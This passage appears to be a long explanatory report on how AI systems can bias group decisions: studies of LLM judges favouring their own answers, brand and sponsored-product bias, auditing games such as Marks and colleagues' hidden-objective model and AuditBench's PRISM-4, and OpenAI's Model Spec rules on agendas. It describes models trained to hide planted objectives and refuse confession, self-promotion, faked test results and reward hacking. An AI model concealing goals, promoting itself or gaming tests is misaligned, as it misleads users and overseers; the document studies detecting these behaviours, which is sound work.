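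Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a control to separate self-preference from other reasons for voting for a worse answer. They measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer when it was the worse of two. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

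The results varied widely:

| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would have found, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced the 2024 study's summarisation experiment, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for the worse summary when GPT-4 had written it than when another model had. This result counts especially against the 2024 study, but it rests on only 59 examples, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were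 worse.

The average doesn't show that 90% of self-preference is imaginary, because it combines judges that favour their own answers with judges that are biased against them. Larger models also tended to have more bias left over. The control could hide some favouritism too. The study tested several sizes of Qwen and Llama, so some of the replacement answers probably came from the judge's own family. If a judge also favours other models in its family, subtracting its votes for them removes part of the bias the study was meant to measure.

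The paper also includes a simple calculation that applies to any vote. To use invented numbers again, suppose a judge's answer is truly better in 70 of 100 contests. The judge votes for itself in 63 of those 70 and in 9 of the other 30, which makes 72 wins, only two more than it deserved. A team that checks only the total would think the judge was almost faultless, even though it took nine undeserved wins and wrongly gave away seven.

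### Some models mark themselves down

Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on 100 tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers counted a model as favouring itself only if it chose its own answer both times.

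From that rate, the researchers subtracted a baseline: how often the same judge chose one particular answer, in both orders, when neither answer was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral:

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
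| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

The claim that the answers were equally good is fairly rough. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the gap the researchers allowed between "equal" answers. Human experts agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of difficult cases, which is respectable but leaves many pairs in which one answer may have been better.

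A bigger problem is that subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preference for a certain style or length, although the researchers say it does. The baseline counts each pair of outside answers in both directions, so a preference for long answers adds as many wins as it takes away. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would choose its own answer 100% of the time against a baseline of 50%. It would score +50 points even though authorship had no effect on its choices.

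So LongCat may simply rate answers in its own style more highly. That would still matter to a team whose members write differently, but the researchers' label for such models, "Machiavellian Judges", is hard to justify because it suggests a strategy that the data don't show.

### What happens when Claude knows which option is its own

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's safety tests, describes a test of whether Claude favours work because of the name attached to it, rather than its writing style. Claude had to choose its favourite from several poems, each attributed to a different AI model. The researchers rotated the attributions so that the same poem was sometimes credited to Claude and sometimes to a competitor. They also ran versions that replaced the models' names with code names. They measured bias as how much more often Claude chose an option when it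 knew the option was attributed to itself. A second test used tables of benchmark scores instead of poems.

All four Claude models in the test favoured poems labelled with their own name, Sonnet 4.5 least. With benchmark scores, Sonnet 4.5 leaned slightly towards itself, Sonnet 4 leaned much further towards itself, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 leaned against themselves. Sonnet 4.5 therefore favours itself a little when its own option is labelled, but marks itself down in Yang and colleagues' test, which relied on the text. These results are compatible because a model can rate its own style poorly and still favour its own name.

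*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at Anthropic that generates such tests automatically. One model invents scenarios and acts them out with the target model, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour being tested. In a typical self-preference scenario, the target model is told that it wrote one of several research abstracts of similar quality and is asked to pick the best. The researchers ran three sets of 100 scenarios on each of 16 models and counted a conversation as showing the behaviour if it scored 7 or more.

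In a closer study of four Claude models, Bloom ranked them in the same order as the system card had, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Giving Sonnet 4 more room to reason reduced its self-preference. It more often declined to judge its own entry because of the conflict of interest, rather than spreading its choices more evenly.

Bloom's rates are more reliable for comparing models than as absolute measures of bias. With three equally good abstracts, a fair judge would pick its own a third of the time, and the researchers counted every such choice as self-preference, whatever reason the model gave. They also didn't control the order of the options, which they assume affects all the models equally.

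Bloom failed to distinguish a Claude model instructed to promote itself from the same model without those instructions, because the ordinary version promoted itself about as much. This test differed from the one with abstracts, and its scenarios often invited Claude to compare itself with human experts. Even so, the result suggests that checking whether an AI praises itself may be an unreliable way to find a hidden instruction, since it may do so without one.

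The tendency may be fading in newer models, at least at Anthropic. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test of whether models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. Ratings rose by less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and by more for Haiku 4.5. An increase that small could still decide between two plans with nearly equal scores.

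### Recommending the maker's product

When someone asks which AI to use, a model that favours itself also favours its maker. Anthropic's automated investigators gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 made-up performance figures in which a competitor beat an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 4.5 recommended the competitor but added that the user should consider newer Claude models. That could be useful advice or a sales pitch, and it would be easier to tell which if Sonnet 4.5 had also mentioned the competitor's newer models. In other conversations, it slightly favoured itself even when rivals had marginally better figures, though it sometimes admitted that it might be biased.

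*DarkBench* (2025) is a set of prompts designed to reveal manipulative conduct in chatbots, including brand bias. According to Gupta and colleagues, 110 of the prompts ask for comparisons between AI companies and their products. The researchers tested 14 models, which gave 1,540 answers about brands out of 9,240 in total. Three models, from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, then judged every answer.

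Across all categories, the judges found manipulative conduct in 48% of conversations, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. These figures are of little use for judging brand bias, because they also cover different problems, such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. In the brand category, the Gemini judge showed the bias the benchmark tests for, rating answers from Gemini models as less deceptive than the GPT and Claude judges did.

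A model that recommends its maker's product may be right, and Anthropic's code names offer a way to check. Researchers could give the model the same facts about each product, once with real names and once with invented ones, and count how often its choice changes.

### Flights, tables and sponsors

A company that deploys a chatbot may also use it to sell other companies' products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an experiment in which 23 leading models acted as assistants for an operator that nudged them towards sponsored flights. Most models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The follow-up ran similar tests on 12 models, ten open-source and two from OpenAI, and produced a result close to one of the original study's main estimates.

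It then tested ways for a user to avoid sponsored recommendations. Asking for a table, in about thirty tokens (perhaps two dozen words), is enough. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models, and to zero in the two from OpenAI. This is encouraging, because a table with prices makes a bad deal much harder to hide. It also suggests that the models were already able to give honest comparisons.

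A group member who asks for a comparison table protects everyone else in the thread. But someone has to suspect that a comparison is needed, and an operator could respond by telling the model to leave out certain columns.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), which is about how people judge advertising in AI answers, summarises a 2025 study in which users often failed to recognise personalised adverts in a chatbot's replies, and sometimes preferred the replies with undisclosed adverts. The quality of the answers doesn't necessarily reveal the adverts either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a chatbot whose performance fell by only about 2% on certain benchmarks when it was instructed to work adverts into its replies.

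People do object to adverts in AI answers when asked directly. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 31 considered such adverts unacceptable and two considered them acceptable. Many of the comments were about trust, including the fear of "hidden advertisements". People can't object to adverts they haven't noticed, so these results are compatible with the finding that people sometimes preferred the undisclosed adverts.

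Adverts can come from software outside the model. *LLMAdBench* describes PILA, a 2026 system that rewrites a finished answer to include sponsored content without changing the underlying model. An auditor who tested the model or read its system prompt would therefore find nothing wrong. Once somebody pastes such an answer into a team's channel, it looks like any other advice, with no trace of who paid for it.

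### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 9 February that the company was starting to show adverts to logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. Its more expensive personal plans and its business and education plans would not have adverts. OpenAI promises to keep conversations private from advertisers. It also says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

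That is a much better arrangement than an advert inside the answer, and most teams with a workplace plan shouldn't see adverts at all. But the promise covers only advertisers, so it doesn't rule out ChatGPT favouring OpenAI's own products. It is also specific to ChatGPT, and doesn't obviously bind a travel company that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model and tells it which flights to push.

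*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises a broader doubt about whether users can know that accuracy still comes before profit if a company trains a model to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI hasn't said that it trains ChatGPT this way, and it could run clearly separate adverts without doing so. But the company will know which topics earn money, and over several years that could affect what it chooses to improve.

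Outsiders could check part of the promise. Users on the Free plan can turn adverts off in exchange for fewer messages, so a researcher could ask the same questions many times with adverts on and off, and count how often each advertiser's name appears in the answers. A difference would be strong evidence that OpenAI had broken its promise, but finding none would be weaker evidence that OpenAI had kept it, because a slant from training would appear equally with adverts on or off.

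### Hiding the author

The obvious remedy for a biased judge is to remove the names. The swapped labels in the 2024 study and Anthropic's poems show that a name can change a model's choice even when the text stays the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) states in its title that labels can push a judge in either direction. Removing the names takes little effort, and a team can still reveal them after the vote.

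Hiding names fails when the judge's preference comes from the text. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries fairly well without labels, and a judge that favours familiar text can prefer its own work without recognising it. Paraphrasing every proposal before the vote might help, but the paraphrasing model would give them all its own style and could then prefer them all. Hiding names is also difficult in a live channel, where the agents have seen each other post.

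The team should also change the order of the proposals and ask again. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the two summaries were swapped, GPT-3.5 reversed 58% and Llama 2 reversed 89%. Those models are old, but the order of a list could distort the choices of a judge like that more than any bias towards its own work.

Asking for more careful judgements has produced mixed results. Yang and colleagues had biased judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then take the majority verdict. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step helped in some cases but increased self-preference in Qwen models, so Bloom's good result with Sonnet 4 may not hold for all models.

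### Excluding self-votes

A team can also stop agents from voting on their own proposals. This removes direct self-preference without anyone having to measure it first, but it doesn't stop a judge from favouring other models in its family. If two agents in a channel run on Claude models, each can still vote for the other's proposals, so the rule would have to cover the whole family. In a channel where most agents come from one company, that could leave very few voters.

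Excluding self-votes can also create an unfairness that wasn't there before. Suppose agents A, B and C submit equally good plans and nobody is biased, but A is a harsh marker who gives everything 5 out of 10, while B and C give everything 7. Without self-votes, the averages are:

| Plan | Scores it receives | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 7 from B, 7 from C | 7 |
| B's | 5 from A, 7 from C | 6 |
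| C's | 5 from A, 7 from B | 6 |

A wins because its plan is the only one A doesn't score. The team can fix this by comparing each score with that judge's average, or by asking for rankings instead of scores. With only three plans, though, each judge ranks two, which gives the team little information.

### Mixed panels

Using judges from different companies limits the effect of any one judge's bias. If a judge gives its own plan an extra 0.6 points, the plan's average on a panel of three rises by only 0.2. A mixed panel also makes bias easier to spot, as in *DarkBench*, where comparison with the GPT and Claude judges revealed Gemini's leniency. Roytburg and colleagues graded open-ended answers with a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, none of which was among the models being judged. At least two judges had to agree. They often did, which suggests that they were consistent but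 doesn't show that they were right.

In a working group, the models that judge the plans have usually submitted plans themselves. If three models each give their own plan the same bonus, the bonuses cancel out. But Yang and colleagues' results suggest that models differ a great deal in how they score their own work. If one of the three adds 0.6 points to its own plan and another takes 0.6 off, the first plan's average score gains 0.4 points on the second's, regardless of merit.

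The bonus doesn't cancel out for people, either. If every AI judge favours its own work, a human member's plan starts 0.2 points behind each of the others, because no model on the panel wrote it. The judges may also favour AI writing in general, and mixing models from different companies wouldn't remove that bias. In the 2024 study, all three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person, though the human summaries may have been worse. A team would need some human judges on the panel to find out.

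## Testing whether auditors can find a hidden agenda

Tests for self-preference work because somebody already suspects it and knows what to measure. An AI in a team's channel could also have an agenda that nobody has thought of. If an audit finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the AI has no hidden agenda or the auditors missed it. To find out how well auditors do, researchers use an auditing game. They train a model to have a tendency they chose and not to reveal it, then give the model to auditors who don't know what the tendency is. Because the researchers know the answer, they can tell when the auditors miss it.

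### Chocolate in the recipes

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which four teams of people investigated the same model and three found its hidden objective.

AI companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters. The objective Marks's team planted was to write whatever reward models score highly, even if users don't want it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's method and repeats it, with some changes, on Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download.

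Marks's team first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations nobody asked for. They then trained it to act on most of these biases and to hide its reason for doing so. One supposed bias was a very low score for any answer that admits to flaws of this kind, so concealment was part of the objective.

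Both teams left five biases out of the second stage. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training the model on the other biases also made it act on those five more often. Learning a list of habits would not explain that increase, which is why the researchers call what the model learned an objective.

The model had learned to hide its agenda when answering as an assistant, so auditors could instead have it write the user's next message or continue a third-person account of an assistant that was behaving strangely. Marks's team reported that the user messages revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the third-person accounts in 11.4%. If the samples are independent, an auditor would need about 250 user messages, or 25 third-person accounts, for a 95% chance that at least one would reveal something. On the replication, both techniques almost always failed.

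### Software auditors

People can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that take their place. One agent could chat with Marks's model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. It found the objective 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on its first idea. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

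Pooling answers from several copies of a model helps less than you might expect. If ten copies each had an independent 13% chance of finding the objective, at least one would find it 75% of the time, but there would usually be eight or nine wrong answers to rule out. Copies of one model are also likely to get stuck on the same ideas, so their chances would probably not be independent.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to identifying the hidden agenda. This is discouraging for a company that rents its AI from a provider, since it normally can't use either method.

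Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers named in advance. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the researchers had used system prompts to set these behaviours, and that the agent had trouble with subtle ones, including self-promotion. Bloom had the same trouble with Claude.

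A third agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours. But it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

### PRISM-4 promotes itself

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 different behaviours, one of which was a subtle bias towards self-promotion, including when summarising information. Summaries are among the main things a group asks of an AI facilitator, so this behaviour is close to what a team should worry about.

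The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a model from an invented company, and planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained Llama on 3,000 conversations in which another model played a PRISM-4 with the behaviour, together with 3,000 ordinary conversations. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluators who had caught PRISM-4 behaving this way. These documents describe the behaviour rather than demonstrate it, but a model that has learned what PRISM-4 is like will behave that way when its system prompt says it is PRISM-4.

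The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method gives the model evasive answers to copy, and the stronger one also marks confessions as answers to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

Self-promotion was one of the easiest behaviours to find. In their summary, Sheshadri and colleagues say that it appeared in nearly every response, as did flattery and attempts to bond with the user. The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, reliably identified self-promotion by chatting with the model, without special tools.

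Many of the other behaviours were harder. The investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each tool. It could always use ordinary chat as well, and it ended each attempt with ten guesses. These are some of the results for all 14 behaviours together:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion in bulk | The model continues many passages of plain text | 58.0% |
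| User messages in bulk | The model writes the user's side of many chats | 53.2% |
| Forced openings in bulk | The model continues many answers that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts from ready-made test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the model's internal activity towards patterns linked to honest answers | 22.3% |

"In bulk" means that another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and ran them all. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. It never used text completion in two thirds of the attempts that offered it.

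The scoring was generous, since one correct guess in ten counted as a success, and "It promotes itself" is a fairly natural guess about any chatbot. Every model also had something planted in it, so the scoring did not penalize false alarms, which would matter a good deal to a team deciding whether to remove an AI from its channel.

### Questions, patterns and internals

Auditors can question a model, look for patterns across many conversations, or examine its internal activity. A hidden agenda can escape all of these.

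Questioning the model is the weakest method, because training can remove confessions almost completely. Before being trained to hide their tendencies, the AuditBench models confessed on about 9% of test prompts if they had learned the tendencies from examples and 51% if they had learned them from descriptions. After the stronger version of that training, the rates were about 1% and 2%. A model might also deny a tendency because it has no record of its training.

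Confessions aren't reliable either. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads and is probably why it did so badly. Grok showed a similar problem without honesty steering when it gave incompatible explanations of its remarks about South Africa.

Patterns across conversations are better evidence because they show what a model does rather than what it admits. Self-promotion is easy to find this way when it is in nearly every answer, but harder to find when it appears only in certain situations. For example, one of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat because it had no reason to say that it worked at Anthropic. When it had the models write user messages in bulk, some of the messages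 came from users who claimed to work there, and it then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Similarly, an AI that favours its maker only when a team is choosing a supplier would show no bias in chats about other subjects, however many were checked.

Results with Petri show that auditors' success depends heavily on which conversations they hold. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with chat alone, but it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator relied too heavily on the transcripts and explored less on its own.

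A model's internal activity can show a link between habits that seem unrelated. Researchers often study this activity with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks it into "features", many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues studied the copy of Marks's model and found one feature that became active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged someone to vote. The same feature responded to the invented documents about reward models. The link between these habits would have been hard to see from the answers alone.

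Interpreting a feature is harder than finding one, though. In the original Llama, the same feature responds to chemistry and machine learning, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditing team to the objective. In AuditBench, some models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The features pointed towards programming contests, but the investigator didn't work out what the models were doing.

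In many cases, investigators didn't need to examine the model's internals. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the investigator's success from 1 in 16 attempts to 8, but generating many responses with forced openings raised it to 15. Even a perfect understanding of a feature wouldn't show whether the AI has changed a group's decisions.

### Swapping the options

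An investigator can measure that change by running the same discussion many times, with and without the AI, and swapping the options around. This doesn't require inspecting the model's internals or guessing its agenda.

Suppose a team has to choose between two suppliers, Alder and Birch. One offer is cheap and the other is fast. In half the groups Alder makes the cheap offer, and in the other half Birch does. The investigator runs each version without an AI and with the AI under test. The figures below, which are invented, give the share of groups that choose Alder:

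| | Alder's offer is cheap | Alder's offer is fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Neutral AI | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Biased AI | 75% | 55% | 65% |

Without an AI, groups lean towards the cheap offer, whoever makes it. The neutral AI strengthens that preference, perhaps by working out the savings, and so helps whichever supplier is cheap. The biased AI helps Alder in both versions. If the investigator had tested only the first version, the two AIs would have looked identical, because each raised Alder's share from 60% to 75%.

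The directional effect is a simple subtraction:

effect on Alder = average with the AI − average without it

This gives 0 for the neutral AI and 15 percentage points for the biased one.

The neutral AI doesn't favour a particular supplier, but it still moved groups 15 points towards the cheap offer. The table can't show whether that was good judgement or a bias towards low prices. Someone other than the AI has to decide whether the cheap offer was better, just as someone else has to judge the answers in a test of self-preference.

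Chance also makes the estimate of the biased AI's effect uncertain. With 100 groups in each version, and each group counted as one result, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6 to 24 points. That requires 400 groups, or 1,200 people in groups of three. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect would require nearly 3,000 groups.

Names aren't the only thing worth swapping:

| What the investigator swaps | What a difference would suggest |
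|---|---|
| The suppliers' names | The AI favours a particular supplier |
| The order of the options | It favours whichever comes first, or last |
| Which supplier the team already uses | It favours staying put, or changing |
| Which supplier most members prefer at the start | It backs the majority, or the minority |

Suppose groups choose the first option on the list 52% of the time without the AI and 64% of the time with it. Neither supplier gains overall, because each is listed first in half the groups. But in a real meeting, somebody writes the list once, and the AI makes that person's first option 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. If the AI writes the list, whichever option it happens to put first gets that advantage.

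Replaying recorded chats with the names swapped, as in the charity example, is cheaper because it needs no new participants. The investigator generates the AI's next message 1,000 times for each version. If the AI asks members to justify choosing Birch much more often than Alder in both versions, its messages favor Alder. This can't show whether the messages would sway anyone, but it is a quick way to decide which AIs to test in the full experiment.

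Researchers have used parts of this method. Sheshadri and colleagues ran test scenarios on each altered model and on the original Llama to check that their planting had worked. The charity study compared groups with and without a facilitator, but neither study swapped the options.

If the test uses real suppliers, a model may know that Alder's support line is terrible, so a preference for Birch would be reasonable even if the two offers were identical. Invented names remove this problem, but they also hide any bias towards a real company, including the AI's maker, so it would be best to run both versions. The investigator also has to choose a decision that the bias affects, since a bias that shows up only in hiring won't appear in a test about suppliers.

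### Planted and accidental tendencies

The main doubt about auditing games is that a planted tendency may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Anthropic warns that artificial behaviours may not be representative of those in real models. AuditBench cites work by Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. An accidental tendency may be spread more widely.

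AuditBench's results give some support to this doubt. Bulk text completion found more than 80% of the behaviours that researchers had planted by training models on descriptions of them. But on models that had learned their behaviour from examples and had the stronger training to hide it, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A likely reason is that the models trained on descriptions had seen thousands of documents about their own behaviour, and reproduced them when continuing plain text. So the best tool in the table owes much of its lead to the way researchers planted the behaviours, and a company that created a bias by accident wouldn't have trained its model on 40,000 documents describing it.

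Sheshadri and colleagues respond that nobody knows which kind of planted model most resembles a future model with a real problem, so researchers should test their tools on many kinds. This is sensible, but every model in such a collection would still have a tendency that somebody put there on purpose.

Better evidence comes from problems that nobody planted. Anthropic says its agent for probing conversations found the "spiritual bliss" state that Claude 4 models can drift into. Anthropic also reports that auditing agents it used in a joint exercise with OpenAI found reward hacking (chasing a high score instead of doing the task properly).

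The AuditBench researchers also trained one behaviour into their models by accident. They scanned 11,060 transcripts for anything they hadn't planted and found 2,240 in which the model finished an answer and then wrote a made-up reply from the user. All but five of those transcripts came from models with the stronger training to hide. This happened because about 11% of the training examples mistakenly taught the models to write the user's side. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments.

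This is encouraging because an open-ended search for odd behavior caught a real, unintended problem. But a slightly slanted summary is much easier to miss in a transcript than a made-up reply from the user, and nobody knows how many such slants audits of real models have missed.

Accidental self-promotion should in one respect be easier to find than the planted kind, because nobody has trained the model to hide it. Claude's preference for poems under its own name appeared as soon as researchers swapped the names. If auditors miss accidental self-promotion, the more likely reason is that the effect is small. PRISM-4 promoted itself in nearly every response, but an AI facilitator could shift a few decisions in a hundred without any single message looking wrong. To find out how faint a slant auditors can detect, researchers could plant self-promotion again with fewer and fewer examples until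 the auditors stop finding it.

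## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what an auditor should find. Nobody knows that about an ordinary product, but people can compare what the model does with what its maker wants it to do. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic does the same in Claude's constitution, which dates from January 2026.

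OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule on this subject, headed "Don't have an agenda". The rule is about steering "the user", and it works fairly well in conversations with only one user.

### From changing minds to having an agenda

OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. Taken literally, this is odd, because accurate information often changes minds. If Ben thinks the last train leaves at eleven, a model that tells him it is timetabled for ten has helped him by changing his mind. The word "try" narrows the instruction slightly, since a model can inform Ben without aiming to persuade him, but an observer can't easily tell which it is doing.

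OpenAI announced the next version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), which lists a group of rules called "Seek the truth together", including one against steering users with an agenda. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025) quotes OpenAI's wish for thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda."

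So the objection shifted from persuasion in general to unsolicited persuasion. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." The model is supposed to argue for taxes.

OpenAI revises the document every few months:

| Version | Changes that matter for groups |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | "Don't try to change anyone's mind" is a default |
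| February 2025 | Steering users with an agenda is out, and so is refusing to discuss a topic |
| September 2025 | A new section, "No other objectives", and a rule that agents stay within an agreed scope |
| October 2025 | Models may sometimes treat the output of a tool as having authority |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announced no change to the agenda rule |
| October 2026 | OpenAI reorganised the document around five values |

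The August entry relies on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). For 18 August, the notes mention relationships with teenagers, false premises in questions, a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and "a few other small changes". The small changes could include a minor edit to the agenda rule, but OpenAI would probably have mentioned a major one.

OpenAI replaced the August version of its Model Spec after ten weeks. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the new version on 29 October 2026. It is built around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

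### What OpenAI means by steering

Under OpenAI's October 2025 rule, a model must never try, directly or indirectly, to steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI gives four examples: psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. Three of the four involve leaving something out, and a summary or a list of options can steer a meeting in the same way.

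The rule is narrower than the list suggests, because it applies only when the model is pursuing a goal. The charity facilitator that left out Alligator's offer to change didn't break it if the facilitator was only repeating striking figures. A second rule, that models should take an objective point of view by default, comes closer to covering the case, because under it a model must describe significant views fairly, whatever its reason for omitting one.

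The words "of its own" also leave out everyone else's agenda. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority:

1. Root rules, which only OpenAI can write and nobody can override.
2. System rules, which OpenAI sets and can vary between products.
3. Developer instructions, from the company that builds an app on the model.
4. User instructions.
5. Guidelines, which give way to mere hints in the conversation.

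An operator's system prompt is mostly a developer instruction in OpenAI's scheme, because OpenAI reserves "system" for itself. Objectivity is a user-level default, so a developer can explicitly switch it off. A travel company may therefore tell the model to favour certain flights, subject to higher rules. A model that complies is following the chain of command rather than an agenda of its own.

OpenAI defends this latitude on the grounds that developers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. Competition is a poor defence against a slant, because people who haven't noticed it have no reason to switch. The argument is plausible for a chatbot that refuses to answer questions, since its users notice and leave.

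Asking the model about its instructions may not help either. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant to keep part of its instructions secret, and the assistant must refuse to reveal that part. In another, a user asks whether the instructions contain a certain word, and the approved reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that" rather than yes or no. OpenAI reasonably prefers a refusal to a lie, but a team that asks its AI whether someone has told it to favour a supplier could get the same reply whether or not anyone has. Revealing a chatbot's aim and instructions halved its influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but a developer may keep this information confidential.

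### When a model may take a side

A model can take a position without having an agenda. Whether OpenAI wants it to depends on the kind of question. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should follow the evidence. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally set out the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On fundamental human rights, it should take a stance and state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

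In OpenAI's examples, someone who asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder should hear the advantages of each, and an answer that dwells on the ethics of adoption is a violation because it moralises. Someone who asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should get a plain yes. Calling that a complex question with many perspectives would also be a violation, which OpenAI calls false neutrality. Grok's even-handed remarks about "white genocide" had the same fault and were also off topic.

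OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to present the strongest arguments for each position and to give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. If most people hold a view that the evidence doesn't support, the model has to decide how much acceptance and evidence should each count, and its choice will please one side more. The Spec isn't meant to be neutral about everything. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, points to its rules against praising violent extremism and against hateful content about protected groups.

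OpenAI concedes that its approach is controversial, because a model may stay neutral on something that many people find morally wrong, but it answers that an AI assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it." It can be hard to assist a group without shaping it. A survey of opinions on euthanasia can serve a committee that is only curious, but when a hospital committee has to adopt a policy, the perspective that comes first or gets the longest paragraph may influence its decision.

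### OpenAI's own instructions

OpenAI could slant ChatGPT with a system message that few people would ever see. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI promises that in products it sells directly to consumers, customisation, personalisation and localisation will never override any principle above the guideline level, except where the law requires localisation. Objectivity is above that level, so OpenAI has in effect promised not to use a system message to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. It also promises to be open about system messages that significantly change the model's behaviour.

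This promise is stronger than it looks because it binds the company with the most power over the model. If xAI had made and kept such a promise, nobody could have told Grok to bring up South Africa. But OpenAI doesn't routinely publish the messages, so outsiders would have to check for a slant in the model's answers.

The promise also doesn't extend to workplace versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages the administrators of an organisation's subscription to follow these principles but doesn't require it, because they may not make sense in every case. A law firm may reasonably want ChatGPT to argue its clients' side, and a charity may not want a balanced discussion of whether charities are useful. But a large share of the meetings in which an AI could influence a collective decision take place at work. An employee who is used to ChatGPT giving both sides at home may expect the same at work,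 even though her employer may have changed it.

### Three people in the user's seat

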